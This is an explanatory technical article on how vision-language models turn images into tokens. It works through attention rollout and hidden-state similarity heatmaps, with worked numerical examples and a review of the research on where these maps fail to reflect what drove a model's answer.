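# Locating the image tokens that drive a vision-language model's answer: attention rollout and hidden-state similarity maps

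## How a vision-language model turns an image into tokens

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text. A user might give it a street photograph, ask "What colour is the bus?" and get the answer "Red". The answer does not show which part of the photograph produced it. The model may have used the side of the bus, or a second bus further down the road, or nothing in the image at all, if buses in its training data were mostly red.

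To find out which parts of an image drove a model's answer, researchers often overlay a heatmap whose bright areas mark the parts that supposedly mattered. Two kinds of heatmap take little extra computation because they reuse numbers the model already computes while answering. Attention rollout multiplies the tables of attention weights from successive layers. A hidden-state similarity map compares the model's internal vector for a word with its internal vector for each part of the image. What either map can show depends on what those numbers represent, which in turn depends on how the image enters the model.

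### From pixels to image tokens

Most open vision-language models consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which is old now but has one of the simplest pipelines.

The model takes the street photograph at 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches 14 pixels on a side, which gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total. The vision encoder is a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It has 24 layers, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), and it turns each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Inside those layers, every patch exchanges information with every other patch, so each output vector also carries some information about the rest of the image. A vector at a sky position, for example, may carry information about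 the bus.

The projector then converts each of these vectors to the size that the language model uses for words. The original LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), did this with a single matrix, while LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that the projector turns a 576 by 1,024 table of numbers into a 576 by 5,120 table. Each row of the output is an image token, a vector that enters the language model and represents one patch or a few merged patches.

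Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that takes every image at 896 by 896 pixels. With the same 14-pixel patches, this gives a 64 by 64 grid, or 4,096 patches. The model averages the encoder's output over 4 by 4 blocks, which leaves 256 vectors in a 16 by 16 grid, and a linear projection turns these into image tokens. Each image token represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels. Although Gemma 3 starts from a much larger image than LLaVA-1.5, its language model receives a coarser grid, 16 by 16 instead of 24 by 24. A heatmap with one value per image token cannot be finer than this grid.

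Newer models no longer use a fixed number of image tokens. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that merges each 2 by 2 group of encoder outputs into one image token, and the number of tokens varies with the size of the image. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes 16-pixel patches, averaging over 3 by 3 blocks, and a maximum number of image tokens that can be set to one of five values from 70 to 1,120. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no vision encoder. It multiplies each raw square of 48 by 48 pixels by one large matrix and adds the square's coordinates, so each image token starts out with information from only its own square. In the other models, a token still matches its patch by position, but it already contains information from elsewhere in the image.

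In some models, the language model also receives the same image region twice. LLaVA-1.5-HD, a high-resolution variant, cuts the image into tiles, encodes each one separately and adds the features of a smaller copy of the whole image. The bus then appears in the tokens of a tile and in those of the smaller copy, so a map that covers only one set leaves out the bus tokens in the other.

### From image tokens to the first answer token

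The language model is a decoder, which produces text one token at a time, a text token being a word or a piece of one. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, write its input as a single sequence,

$$Z^0 = [Z_v; Z_t],$$

where $Z_v$ holds the image tokens and $Z_t$ the text tokens. Real prompts are messier. They also contain system instructions, markers for the user's and the assistant's turns, and line breaks, and all of these take part in the computation on the same footing as the bus.

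The sequence passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and 34 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. After each layer the model holds one vector for every token, image tokens included. That vector is the token's hidden state, written here as $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for token $i$ after layer $\ell$. A layer does not overwrite the hidden state. It computes a change and adds it to what was there, an arrangement known as a residual connection. Leaving out some rescaling steps,

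$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}.$$

The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Attention is the only step at which information moves from one token to another, and every layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel. From the incoming hidden states, a head computes three vectors per token with three learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The attention weight with which token $i$ reads from token $j$ is a softmax of scaled query-key products,

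$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})},$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of one reading token add up to 1. The head's output for token $i$ is the weighted sum $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. The value vector is thus what actually travels, and the attention weight only sets the proportion. A weight of 0.3 on a token whose value vector is close to zero moves almost nothing.

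Decoders also apply a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so $a_{ij} = 0$ whenever $j > i$. This is natural for text, since later words do not exist yet when the model writes. But if an image comes before the question, its tokens cannot attend to the question, and their hidden states are identical at every layer whatever the user asks. Only tokens after the image can combine information from the image and the question. The mask also treats patches unequally. In LLaVA-1.5's decoder, the top-left patch can attend to no other patch, while the bottom-right one can attend to all 575 others.

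Some models modify the plain causal mask. Gemma 3 lets image tokens attend to one another in both directions, as Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. The model in *PaliGemma* (2024) applies the causal mask only to the answer, so its image tokens also attend to the question. In five of every six layers, Gemma 3 also limits each token to attending back over a span of 1,024 tokens. The image is well within this span for a short question placed directly after it, but tokens far enough into a long reply have attention weights of exactly zero on the image in those layers.

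Besides using ordinary image tokens, Qwen3-VL takes features from three intermediate depths of the vision encoder and adds them directly to the image tokens' hidden states in the first three layers of the language model. This additional visual information doesn't enter through the decoder's attention heads, so the decoder's attention weights don't capture it.

After the last transformer layer, the model passes the hidden state of the prompt's last token through an output layer, which scores every entry in the vocabulary (about 262,000 in Gemma 3). The highest-scoring entry, say "Red", becomes the first answer token. The model appends it to the sequence and repeats the procedure for the next token.

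Kang and colleagues read their attention maps from the last token of the input text because, they reasoned, it could have gathered information from the whole sentence. Whether this is the right token to use depends on the wording of the answer. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) had four models name a fruit in a picture in the form "The fruit in the image is strawberry", then answer an unrelated sum. Attention to the image peaked at the name of the fruit, the seventh word, and fell during the sum. A heatmap for the first answer token would have shown the model's attention as it produced "The", rather than the name of the fruit.

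### Routing, resemblance and dependence

A heatmap that highlights the bus in the street photograph could be read in three ways. The model may have attended to those patches while answering (routing), their hidden states may resemble that of the word "bus" (resemblance), or the answer may have depended on them, so that different patches would have produced a different answer (dependence). The question of which patches drove an answer is about dependence, but attention rollout starts from routing and a similarity map starts from resemblance.

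Attention, hidden-state similarity and influence on the answer can pick out different image tokens. An attention weight compares two hidden states after separate learned matrices have turned them into a query and a key, and the softmax then normalizes the result against the scores of every other token in reach. A similarity map compares the hidden states directly, so two tokens can be similar while almost no attention passes between them. Zimmermann and Boussard (2025) make this point in *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, a critique of similarity heatmaps for searching scanned documents. They add that cosine similarity, the usual measure, takes no account of the model's output. Covering a patch and running the model again does measure the effect on the output. They also list attention distributions among the more faithful alternatives, even though they had just cited work in which attention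 often failed to reflect what mattered. Gupta and colleagues are more careful. They treat a peak in attention as a lead, then block that attention to see whether the response breaks.

Dependence needs an intervention of some kind. For a set of patches $S$ and an answer $y$, one way to write it is

$$D(S) = \log p(y \mid \text{image}) - \log p(y \mid \text{image without } S),$$

the drop in the answer's log-probability when $S$ is gone. Even this leaves an ambiguity. A set of patches is necessary if the model no longer gives the answer without it, and sufficient if the model still gives the answer when everything else is gone. The side of a red bus may cover forty patches. Any five of them might be sufficient for "Red", and then no single one is necessary, because the others show the same colour. If the question is whether the bus is taller than the van, the patches on the bus are probably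 necessary but cannot be sufficient, since the van matters too. A deletion test that covers one small region at a time will find little in the first case, however much the model relied on the bus.

Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, measured such a case using whole sets of image features instead of patches. Their model, DeepStack-L-Vicuna-7B, receives an overview of the image as 576 tokens at its input and a higher-resolution version at deeper layers. On questions about the attributes of objects in photographs, it scored 79.50% with both versions intact. It still scored at least 76.05% when they zeroed either one, so it needed only one of the two to come close to its usual accuracy.

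They also gave the two versions different content by recolouring one object from red to blue in only one of them. Editing the higher-resolution version changed 63% of the answers about that object, while editing the overview changed 5%. So although removing the higher-resolution version barely reduced accuracy on ordinary images, that version mostly decided the answer when the two disagreed. The 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models build on the same design but showed the reverse pattern, so the architecture alone is not enough to predict which input will dominate. In those models, edits to the ordinary image tokens changed 65 to 74% of the answers, and edits to the features that enter later changed none.

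### Which models the evidence covers

Attention rollout requires the attention weights of every layer, and a similarity map requires the hidden states. A company that offers a model only through a website or an API normally returns only text. Almost all the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run the models and record their attention weights and hidden states.

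These models are mostly small. Gupta and colleagues used four models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, Kang and colleagues used ten of 1.3 to 13 billion, and Du and colleagues used nine open checkpoints of 2 to 32 billion. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), which studies the internals of vision encoders, uses models up to Gemma 3 27B. Qwen3-VL also has a 235-billion-parameter version, which Du and colleagues did not test.

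The Gemma models rank well below the strongest systems on Arena, a leaderboard based on blind human comparisons of models' text answers. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 report lists Gemma 3 27B at 157th and Gemma 4 31B at 43rd in June 2026. These rankings are only a rough guide because they cover text, not images. But a finding about heatmaps in LLaVA-1.5 or Gemma 3 may not hold for a leading closed model, and outsiders cannot compute the heatmaps for such a model to check. They can still cover the bus in the image and ask the question again, since that only requires sending an image and reading the reply.

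## How attention rollout is computed and what it omits

At each layer of the language model, an image token's hidden state takes in more information from other tokens. When the answer position attends to a patch of road below a bus, it may therefore be picking up information about the bus, even though a map of the last layer's attention weights would highlight the road. Attention rollout is meant to correct for this by tracing the weights back through every layer to the first layer's input tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced the method for text models, and other researchers later applied it to image classifiers and vision-language models.

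### The algorithm

Abnar and Zuidema start from the residual connection. If a layer did nothing except add an attention-weighted mixture of hidden states to what was already there, the hidden states $V$ would change as

$$V_{\ell+1} = V_\ell + A V_\ell = (A + I)V_\ell,$$

where $A$ is the attention matrix, with one row per reading token, and $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of $A + I$ adds up to 2, so they halve it. For one answer, the procedure is:

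1. In each layer, average the attention matrices of all heads into one matrix $A^{(\ell)}$.
2. Mix it with the identity matrix: $\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5A^{(\ell)} + 0.5I$.
3. Multiply the mixed matrices from the first layer to the last, putting each new layer on the left: $R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}$.
4. Take the row of $R$ for the answer position, which is the prompt's last token if the first answer token is the one to explain.
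5. Keep the columns of the image tokens, usually rescale them to add up to 1, and lay them out as a grid.

After the multiplication, $R_{ij}$ is the total weight of all routes from token $i$ after the last layer to token $j$ at the input. The weight of a route is the product of the weights along it. For example, one route runs from the answer position to a bus patch in the last layer and stays at that patch through all earlier layers. Another runs from the answer position to the word "bus" in the question, and from there to the patch a few layers earlier. Rollout can therefore give a high value to a patch that the answer position never attended to directly.

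### A worked example with three tokens

Take an invented model with two layers, one head and three tokens. P1 is a patch of background, P2 is a patch of the object in question, and T is the answer position. They come in that order, under a causal mask, with these attention matrices:

$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.3 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

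Mixing with the identity matrix turns T's row in layer 2 into (0.25, 0.15, 0.6). In layer 1, the mixed rows are (1, 0, 0) for P1, (0.25, 0.75, 0) for P2 and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) for T. T's row of the product is the sum of these three rows, weighted by T's mixed weights in layer 2:

$$0.25\,(1, 0, 0) + 0.15\,(0.25, 0.75, 0) + 0.6\,(0.3, 0.1, 0.6) = (0.4675,\ 0.1725,\ 0.36).$$

P1 has 73% of the 0.64 that rollout assigns to the two patches, compared with 62.5% (0.5 out of 0.8) in the last layer's raw attention. Part of the increase comes from layer 1, where T attends to P1 even more strongly. The rest comes through P2. T attends to P2 in layer 2, but P2 attends to P1 in layer 1, so rollout moves 0.0375, a quarter of T's layer-2 weight on P2, from the object (P2) to the background (P1).

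The method is designed to make this transfer, which would be correct if P2's hidden state were one quarter background by then. But the method gets that quarter by halving P2's attention weight of 0.5 in the fixed mixing step. It never measures how much of P2's hidden state came from P1.

### Attention flow and the original tests

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which uses the same mixed matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. An input token's score is the most that can flow to it from the answer position through the network. Each route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along a route, so each additional weight below 1 shrinks the product.

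In the three-token example, 0.25 can flow from T to P1 directly in layer 2, 0.15 through P2, and 0.3 by staying at T and then moving to P1 in layer 1, for a maximum flow of 0.70. The maximum flow to P2 is 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25. P1's value is 74% of the sum of the two, close to the 73% from rollout. The flow values of all the tokens do not add up to 1, because each maximum is calculated as if that token alone could use the full capacity of every connection.

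Attention flow takes far more computation than rollout. According to Abnar and Zuidema, computation grows in proportion to $d n^2$ for rollout and $d^2 n^4$ for flow, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of tokens. The rollout figure holds if only one row is needed, because that row can be multiplied back through the layers without building the full product. For 32 layers and 600 tokens, roughly the size of a short question to LLaVA-1.5, the expression for rollout is about 12 million and the one for flow is about 130 trillion. These are growth rates rather than running times, but the difference may help explain why later work on vision-language models built on rollout.

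The original tests used a small text model with 6 layers, 8 heads and no causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema trained it to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, and it reached 96% accuracy. They then replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct class changed. For 2,000 sentences, they computed the rank correlation between these changes and each kind of attention score. The average correlation was 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. With input gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input, the correlations were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61, in the same order.

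These results are the main reason for preferring rollout to the last layer's attention, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Raw attention in the first layer correlated at 0.69 with the word-removal scores and 0.53 with the gradients, almost the same as rollout over all six layers. In this model, the first layer's attention alone would therefore have given nearly all the benefit, without multiplying attention matrices across layers. On a second model, a DistilBERT trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, all three methods correlated very weakly with the gradients (0.09 for raw attention in the last layer, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow).

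Abnar and Zuidema also warned that rollout and flow would be biased towards the first tokens in a decoder, because a causal mask naturally gives those tokens more attention. They wrote that the attention weights would first need to be normalized for how many tokens each position can attend to. Most vision-language models are decoders with a causal mask, but the standard rollout formula does not include this normalization.

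### Why depth distorts the product

In the three-token model, P1 can attend only to itself, so its row is (1, 0, 0) in every mixed matrix. As rollout traces weight back through the layers, any weight that reaches P1 stays there. Some of the weight on P2 and T also moves to P1 at each layer, so P1's share keeps growing.

This distortion is small with two layers. But if the model had ten layers, all with the attention weights of layer 2, P1 would receive 62.5% of T's attention to the image in each layer, while rollout would assign it 95%.

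If every other token gives the first token a weight of at least 0.1 in each mixed matrix, which means at least 0.2 in raw attention, the total weight on all other tokens shrinks by at least a tenth per layer. After 32 layers, at most $0.9^{32}$, or about 3%, is left for everything except the first token. Raw attention weights of 0.2 are plausible because language models often have attention sinks at the start of the sequence.

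In a real prompt, the first token is usually a text marker instead of a patch, so the absorbed weight leaves the image. Rescaling the image columns to add up to 1 hides how little weight was left and still doesn't make the comparison between patches fair. If a start token S precedes P1, P2 and T, and every token spreads its attention equally over itself and all earlier tokens, T gives P1 and P2 the same weight in every layer. Yet after 32 layers, S holds 99.97% of T's row, and P1 has about 47 times as much of the remainder as P2. The rescaled map would show P1 at 98% and P2 at 2%. When patches are ordered row by row from the top left, this favours the top of the picture.

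Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of this result for stacks of attention layers without residual connections. Provided the model's weight matrices stay bounded, the product of the attention matrices under a causal mask converges on the first token whatever the text contains. The share of token $j$ after $t$ layers is at most a constant times

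$$(1 - (j-1)\epsilon)^t,$$

for some small positive $\epsilon$, a limit that falls faster the later the token comes.

Where the weight ends up depends on the attention mask. Wu and colleagues find that if each token can attend only to a limited span of earlier tokens, as in most of Gemma 3's layers, the product still converges on the first token, but more slowly. If a block of tokens at the start can attend to one another in both directions, the product converges on the whole block, and every token in it keeps some of the weight. PaliGemma's image and question form such a block, so its image tokens should not lose their weight in the same way. Gemma 3's image tokens also attend to one another in both directions, but any text marker before the image still attends only backwards, so the weight still collects on the very first token.

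Position encodings, which mark each token's place in the sequence, often have the opposite effect, favouring nearby tokens. For a linear penalty of $m$ per token of distance, Wu and colleagues show that after $t$ layers the weight peaks about $t/(e^m - 1)$ tokens before the reading token. With $m = 0.1$ and 32 layers, the peak is roughly 300 tokens back. In a 24 by 24 image placed just before a short question, it would fall near the middle rows, regardless of their content. According to the same analysis, rotary encodings, which LLaVA-1.5 and the Qwen models use, have a much weaker effect of this kind.

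Rollout's emphasis on the first tokens would be correct if the model's answers really did depend mostly on them. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, using ten text models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured how sensitive the predicted next word was to each input token, averaged the results by position over many texts, and compared this profile with three versions of the rollout product: one with no residual connection, one with the usual half-and-half mixing, and one with a mixing weight measured separately in each layer.

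The measured profiles were broad and often U-shaped, with more influence at both ends of the text than in the middle, rather than collapsed onto the first token. Herasimchyk and colleagues scored each version by the average distance its weight would have to move to match the measured profile, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and text corpus, the distance was 0.62 without a residual connection, 0.60 with half-and-half mixing and 0.09 with measured mixing. Half-and-half mixing, which is meant to represent the residual connection, was therefore hardly better than leaving the connection out.

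The measured mixing weight for layer $t$ compares the lengths of the vectors involved,

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lVert X_t \rVert + \lVert \text{Attn}_t \rVert - \lVert X_{t-1} \rVert}{2\lVert X_t \rVert},$$

where $X_{t-1}$ and $X_t$ are the hidden states before and after the attention step and $\text{Attn}_t$ is what attention added. Suppose the hidden states have length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 1 at a right angle to them. Then $\lambda_t$ is about 0.05, where standard rollout would use 0.5. A raw weight of 0.2 on the first token becomes 0.01 in the mixed matrix instead of 0.1, and after 32 layers 72% of the weight can remain on other tokens instead of 3%.

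Herasimchyk and colleagues also extended the theorem by Wu and colleagues, showing that with a residual connection, the product collapses if and only if the sum of the mixing weights grows without bound as layers are added. Standard rollout uses a constant weight of one half, so it always collapses eventually.

Their experiment, which included no vision-language models, shows that standard mixing gets the influence of *positions* wrong, but not that measured mixing would pick out the right patch in a photograph. The profiles are averages over a thousand texts, and for some of the models the authors deliberately removed the content of the text from the attention weights.

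Even without a causal mask, the rows of the rollout matrix become more alike as layers are added. In *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 blood and health measurements, each one token. They then computed the rollout matrix's Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows. It ranges from 0, when all rows are identical, to 1, when at least two rows have no overlap.

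The coefficient fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.0000015 with 20. In the deeper models, rollout produced nearly the same scores for every starting token. The equivalent in a vision-language model would be the same heatmap for every word.

Most of this decline follows from the formula. If all tokens in a layer had the same attention weights, mixing in half an identity matrix would halve the coefficient at each layer, giving 0.125 after 3 layers and about 0.000001 after 20. The measured values are close to these. The models' accuracy barely changed with depth, so changes in accuracy don't explain why the rows converged.

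Biccari and colleagues found that the common row was further from uniform in trained models than in untrained ones, so it reflects some training. But its ranking of all 72 measurements had a near-zero correlation with a ranking based on gradient estimates of how much each measurement mattered for the prediction. Still, the two rankings shared between half and about three quarters of their top six measurements on average, depending on depth. They conclude that rollout describes how attention propagates, and that its scores are neither causal effects nor reliable attributions.

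### What the product leaves out

Correct mixing would still leave a product of attention weights, and the model computes a good deal more than that.

Attention rollout leaves out the value vectors. In layer 2 of the three-token example, T receives $0.5v_1 + 0.3v_2 + 0.2v_T$. If P1's value vector has length 0.1 and P2's has length 2, the background patch contributes a vector of length 0.05 and the object patch one of length 0.6. The object's contribution is twelve times as large, even though the background has the highest attention weight.

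Attention rollout also omits the direction of the value vectors. A patch showing a second vehicle might lower the score of "bus" and raise that of "van", but every entry in a rollout matrix is zero or positive, so evidence against the answer looks the same as evidence for it. Two contributions can also point in opposite directions and cancel out, yet both patches are bright on the map.

Averaging over heads hides specialized heads. If one of 32 heads puts a weight of 0.9 on the bus and the others put none there, the average is 0.028. A dozen heads that each put 0.1 on a corner of the sky would produce a higher average there, even if those heads had no effect on the answer.

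The product omits the feed-forward part of each layer, which can amplify or remove what attention brought in. Rollout assumes that the contents of a hidden state keep their proportions as they pass through the feed-forward part.

Attention rollout also doesn't distinguish between candidate answers at the same position. Steps 1 to 5 use the attention weights and the index of a position, but nothing from the output layer. If the model gives "red" a probability of 51% and "blue" 49%, both words get the same map, so the map doesn't show why the model chose "red" over "blue".

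Finally, the product leaves out whatever the vision encoder mixed into the image tokens beforehand.

Some of these gaps can be closed without changing rollout's overall design. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) criticized rollout for giving the residual connection and attention equal influence. Their method, ALTI, replaces each attention matrix with a matrix of measured contributions and multiplies these matrices as rollout does. For each pair of tokens, ALTI computes the vector that token $j$ adds to token $i$ after the value and output matrices and the layer's rescaling step. The residual connection counts as part of what a token contributes to itself. The closer token $j$'s vector is to the complete output for token $i$, the larger its contribution.

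A token with a tiny value vector therefore gets a low score even if it receives a lot of attention. Ferrando and colleagues report that, in tests on text classifiers, removing the words ALTI ranked highest reduced the model's confidence more than removing the words gradient methods chose. ALTI leaves out the feed-forward layers and the output word. It also sets the contribution of any vector too far from the output to zero, so it has no negative scores.

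### Weighting attention by gradients

A gradient can bring in the output word. In 2021, Chefer and colleagues extended rollout to transformers that process images by combining attention with gradients, an approach known as gradient-weighted relevance. In a simple form, one takes the score $y$ of the chosen answer word before the final softmax and computes how much it would change if a given attention weight increased slightly. Each attention weight is multiplied by that gradient, negative products become zero, and only then are the heads averaged:

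$$\bar{A}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{(\ell,h)}} \odot A^{(\ell,h)}\right)^{+}.$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative entries to zero. In the product, $I + \bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ replaces $\hat{A}^{(\ell)}$.

This one change fills several of the gaps. A head's output for token $i$ is $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$, so the gradient with respect to $a_{ij}$ is

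$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{ij}} = g_i \cdot v_j,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that output. The length and direction of the value vector now count. The effect of all later layers, feed-forward parts included, enters through $g_i$. Heads that have no influence on the answer receive gradients near zero, and "red" and "blue" get different maps because their scores have different gradients. If, in the three-token example, a little more attention to P1 would not change the score of the answer, P1 drops out of that layer even though it has the largest weight.

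Computing the gradient requires a backward pass through the model, which needs much more memory than recording attention weights. The gradient also describes only the effect of small changes. When many patches show the same red paint, slightly changing the weight on any one of them may hardly affect the answer, so all of them can receive low scores. Because the formula discards negative products, the map also omits patches that counted against the answer.

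In *GMAR*, Jo, Jang and Park (2025) use gradients more sparingly. They compute one weight per head from the size of its gradients, ignoring their sign, and apply it to the head's whole attention matrix. To test this on an image classifier with 200 classes, they showed the model only the part of each picture that a map highlighted and measured how much its confidence fell. The average drop was 25.8% with plain rollout, 22.1% with the better of their two variants, and 22.6% with Grad-CAM, an older gradient method designed for convolutional networks. The model's confidence rose in 46.2% of cases with plain rollout, 55.9% with the same GMAR variant, and 65.8% with Grad-CAM. Gradients therefore improved rollout, but it is not clear that combining the two works much better than using gradients alone.

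Their printed formula also departs from the original algorithm by adding the identity matrix after each multiplication instead of mixing it into each layer's matrix beforehand. With two layers, this omits the route in which a token attends to a patch in layer 1 and keeps that information in layer 2. Two programs labeled "attention rollout" can therefore produce different maps from the same weights.

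### Decomposed Attention Fusion

Han, Hyun and colleagues (2025) developed a more elaborate, gradient-free correction to rollout for vision-language models in *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation*. Their task is to find and outline an object in a video from a description such as "the player who served the ball". They ask the model to name the object and use rollout from the last token to locate it. They found that the rollout map alone was too noisy for this, with high values in irrelevant regions.

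Their first change is to weight the heads when averaging them. In each layer, they take the largest attention weight that a head puts on any image token, for each reading token, and average these maxima to get the head's weight. The head with the highest value gets a weight of 1. A head that attends mainly to text then adds little to the map. But the rule measures only how strongly a head attends to the image, so a head that attends strongly to the same irrelevant patch for every question would also receive a high weight.

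The second change deals with such patches. Han and colleagues compute another rollout map from a prompt that asks the model to describe the background without the object. They smooth both maps, subtract the background map from the object map and set negative values to zero, so a patch that is bright under both prompts mostly cancels out.

The subtraction should also remove some of the positional distortion. When a causal mask applies and the image comes before the question, the image tokens' rows in every attention matrix are the same under both prompts, so any shift of weight towards the top of the image through those rows appears in both maps. Han and colleagues do not test this separately.

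They also start the product at the middle layer, layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This gave better results than starting at layer 7 on both datasets they examined, which fits the argument that long products lose information, although the early layers' attention may just be less useful. But a product that starts halfway doesn't trace back to the input, because its columns represent the image tokens' hidden states at that depth, after earlier layers have mixed them. Finally, they average maps of the whole video with sharper maps of single frames.

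For the main results, a separate segmentation model, SAM2, outlines the object using points taken from the finished map. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two video datasets. Each score is the mean of two measures, overlap with the labelled object and accuracy of its contour, on a scale up to 100.

| Version of the method | Ref-DAVIS | ReasonVOS |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rollout, all other steps kept | 68.4 | 56.8 |
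| No background subtraction, all other steps kept | 61.9 | 58.4 |
| Full method | 75.2 | 63.9 |
| Full method, outline taken from the map without SAM2 | 25.3 | 20.6 |

Head weighting added about 7 points on both datasets. The subtraction added 13 points on Ref-DAVIS and 5.5 on ReasonVOS. Without SAM2, the subtraction raised the Ref-DAVIS score from 14.5 to 25.3, so it improves the maps themselves and not only how SAM2 responds to them. But most of the final score depends on SAM2. SAM2 can outline an object well from a few bright points on it, so a score of 75 can come from a map that covers the object poorly. Han and colleagues describe the maps as too coarse for precise segmentation but good enough to guide SAM2.

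These scores measure whether the map found the object, not whether the model's answer depended on it. In *SteerSeg*, Cheraghian, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL describe the target object in 132 examples from ReasonVOS. Human judges found that it had identified the right object in 115 of them, but Decomposed Attention Fusion produced an accurate outline in only 55.7% of those 115. Some of the failures may have come from SAM2 or the selection of points, and the description came from a different prompt than the map. Still, a user who judged the model by its map would often have wrongly concluded that it had missed the object.

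Cheraghian and colleagues respond by training a small set of additional input vectors so that the rollout map matches labelled outlines. They read the map from the row of the word that names the object, which the model can compute only after that word is in the sequence. This is reasonable for outlining objects, but it has a serious drawback as an explanation of an answer. The added vectors change the model's computation, and training rewards maps that cover the labelled object whether or not the original answer depended on it.

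## How hidden-state similarity maps are computed and what they omit

A hidden-state similarity map compares the hidden state of one text token with that of every image token and highlights the closest matches. It uses no attention weights, so it does not trace where information could have travelled. Attention rollout does trace this, by multiplying attention matrices across layers, but it does not account for what the information was.

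For the street photograph and the question "What colour is the bus?", the procedure is:

1. Choose a text token $t$, such as the word "bus" in the question, and a layer $\ell$.
2. Run the model once and keep the hidden state $h_t^{(\ell)}$ of the text token and the hidden state $h_i^{(\ell)}$ of each image token.
3. For each image token, compute the cosine similarity

$$s_i = \frac{h_t^{(\ell)} \cdot h_i^{(\ell)}}{\lVert h_t^{(\ell)} \rVert \, \lVert h_i^{(\ell)} \rVert}.$$

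4. Lay the values out on the patch grid, 24 by 24 for LLaVA-1.5, and colour them.

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. It is also symmetric, so a map can't show whether information moved from the patch to the word, from the word to the patch, or in neither direction.

With 576 image tokens of 5,120 numbers each, step 3 takes a few million multiplications, a tiny fraction of what the model does to produce one word. The colouring in step 4 needs more care because plotting software usually stretches the values so that the lowest is dark and the highest is bright. A map with cosines between 0.80 and 0.83 then shows as much contrast as one with cosines between 0 and 0.8, and a photograph with no bus in it still gets a bright spot for "bus".

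### A patch that no token attends to

The invented model from the discussion of rollout had a background patch P1, an object patch P2 and an answer position T. This example adds a patch P3 between P2 and T. P3 looks just like the object, but no other token attends to it in either layer. The other attention weights stay the same. At the chosen layer, the hidden states are (0, 1) for T, (1, 0) for P1, and (0.6, 0.8) for both P2 and P3. All four vectors have length 1, so each vector's cosine with T is its second coordinate.

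Suppose also that P1's value vectors are zero, so P1 adds nothing to any token that attends to it.

| Patch | Share of rollout's weight on the image | Cosine with T | What T receives from the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, background | 73% | 0 | Nothing |
| P2, object | 27% | 0.8 | Information about the object |
| P3, lookalike | 0% | 0.8 | Nothing |

Rollout correctly excludes P3 but ranks P1 first. The similarity map excludes P1, as it should, but can't separate P2 from P3, even though P3 has no route to the answer position and changing its content could not change the answer. A similar case might occur in a real photograph with a second bus in the background that the model barely attends to when answering a question about the first.

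Multiplying the two maps would single out P2 here, but only because the two methods are wrong on different patches. A patch with high attention, high similarity to the word and a value vector of zero would still score high in the product.

P1 could also affect the answer even though it contributes no content to it. Half of T's attention in layer 2 goes to P1. If P1 were removed, the softmax would spread that half over the remaining tokens, and T's weight on P2 would rise from 0.3 to 0.6, which could change the answer.

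### Choosing the text token and the layer

*Encoded but Unused* (2026) notes that a causal mask keeps a question placed after the image from affecting the image tokens, so the question can change a similarity map only through the text token.

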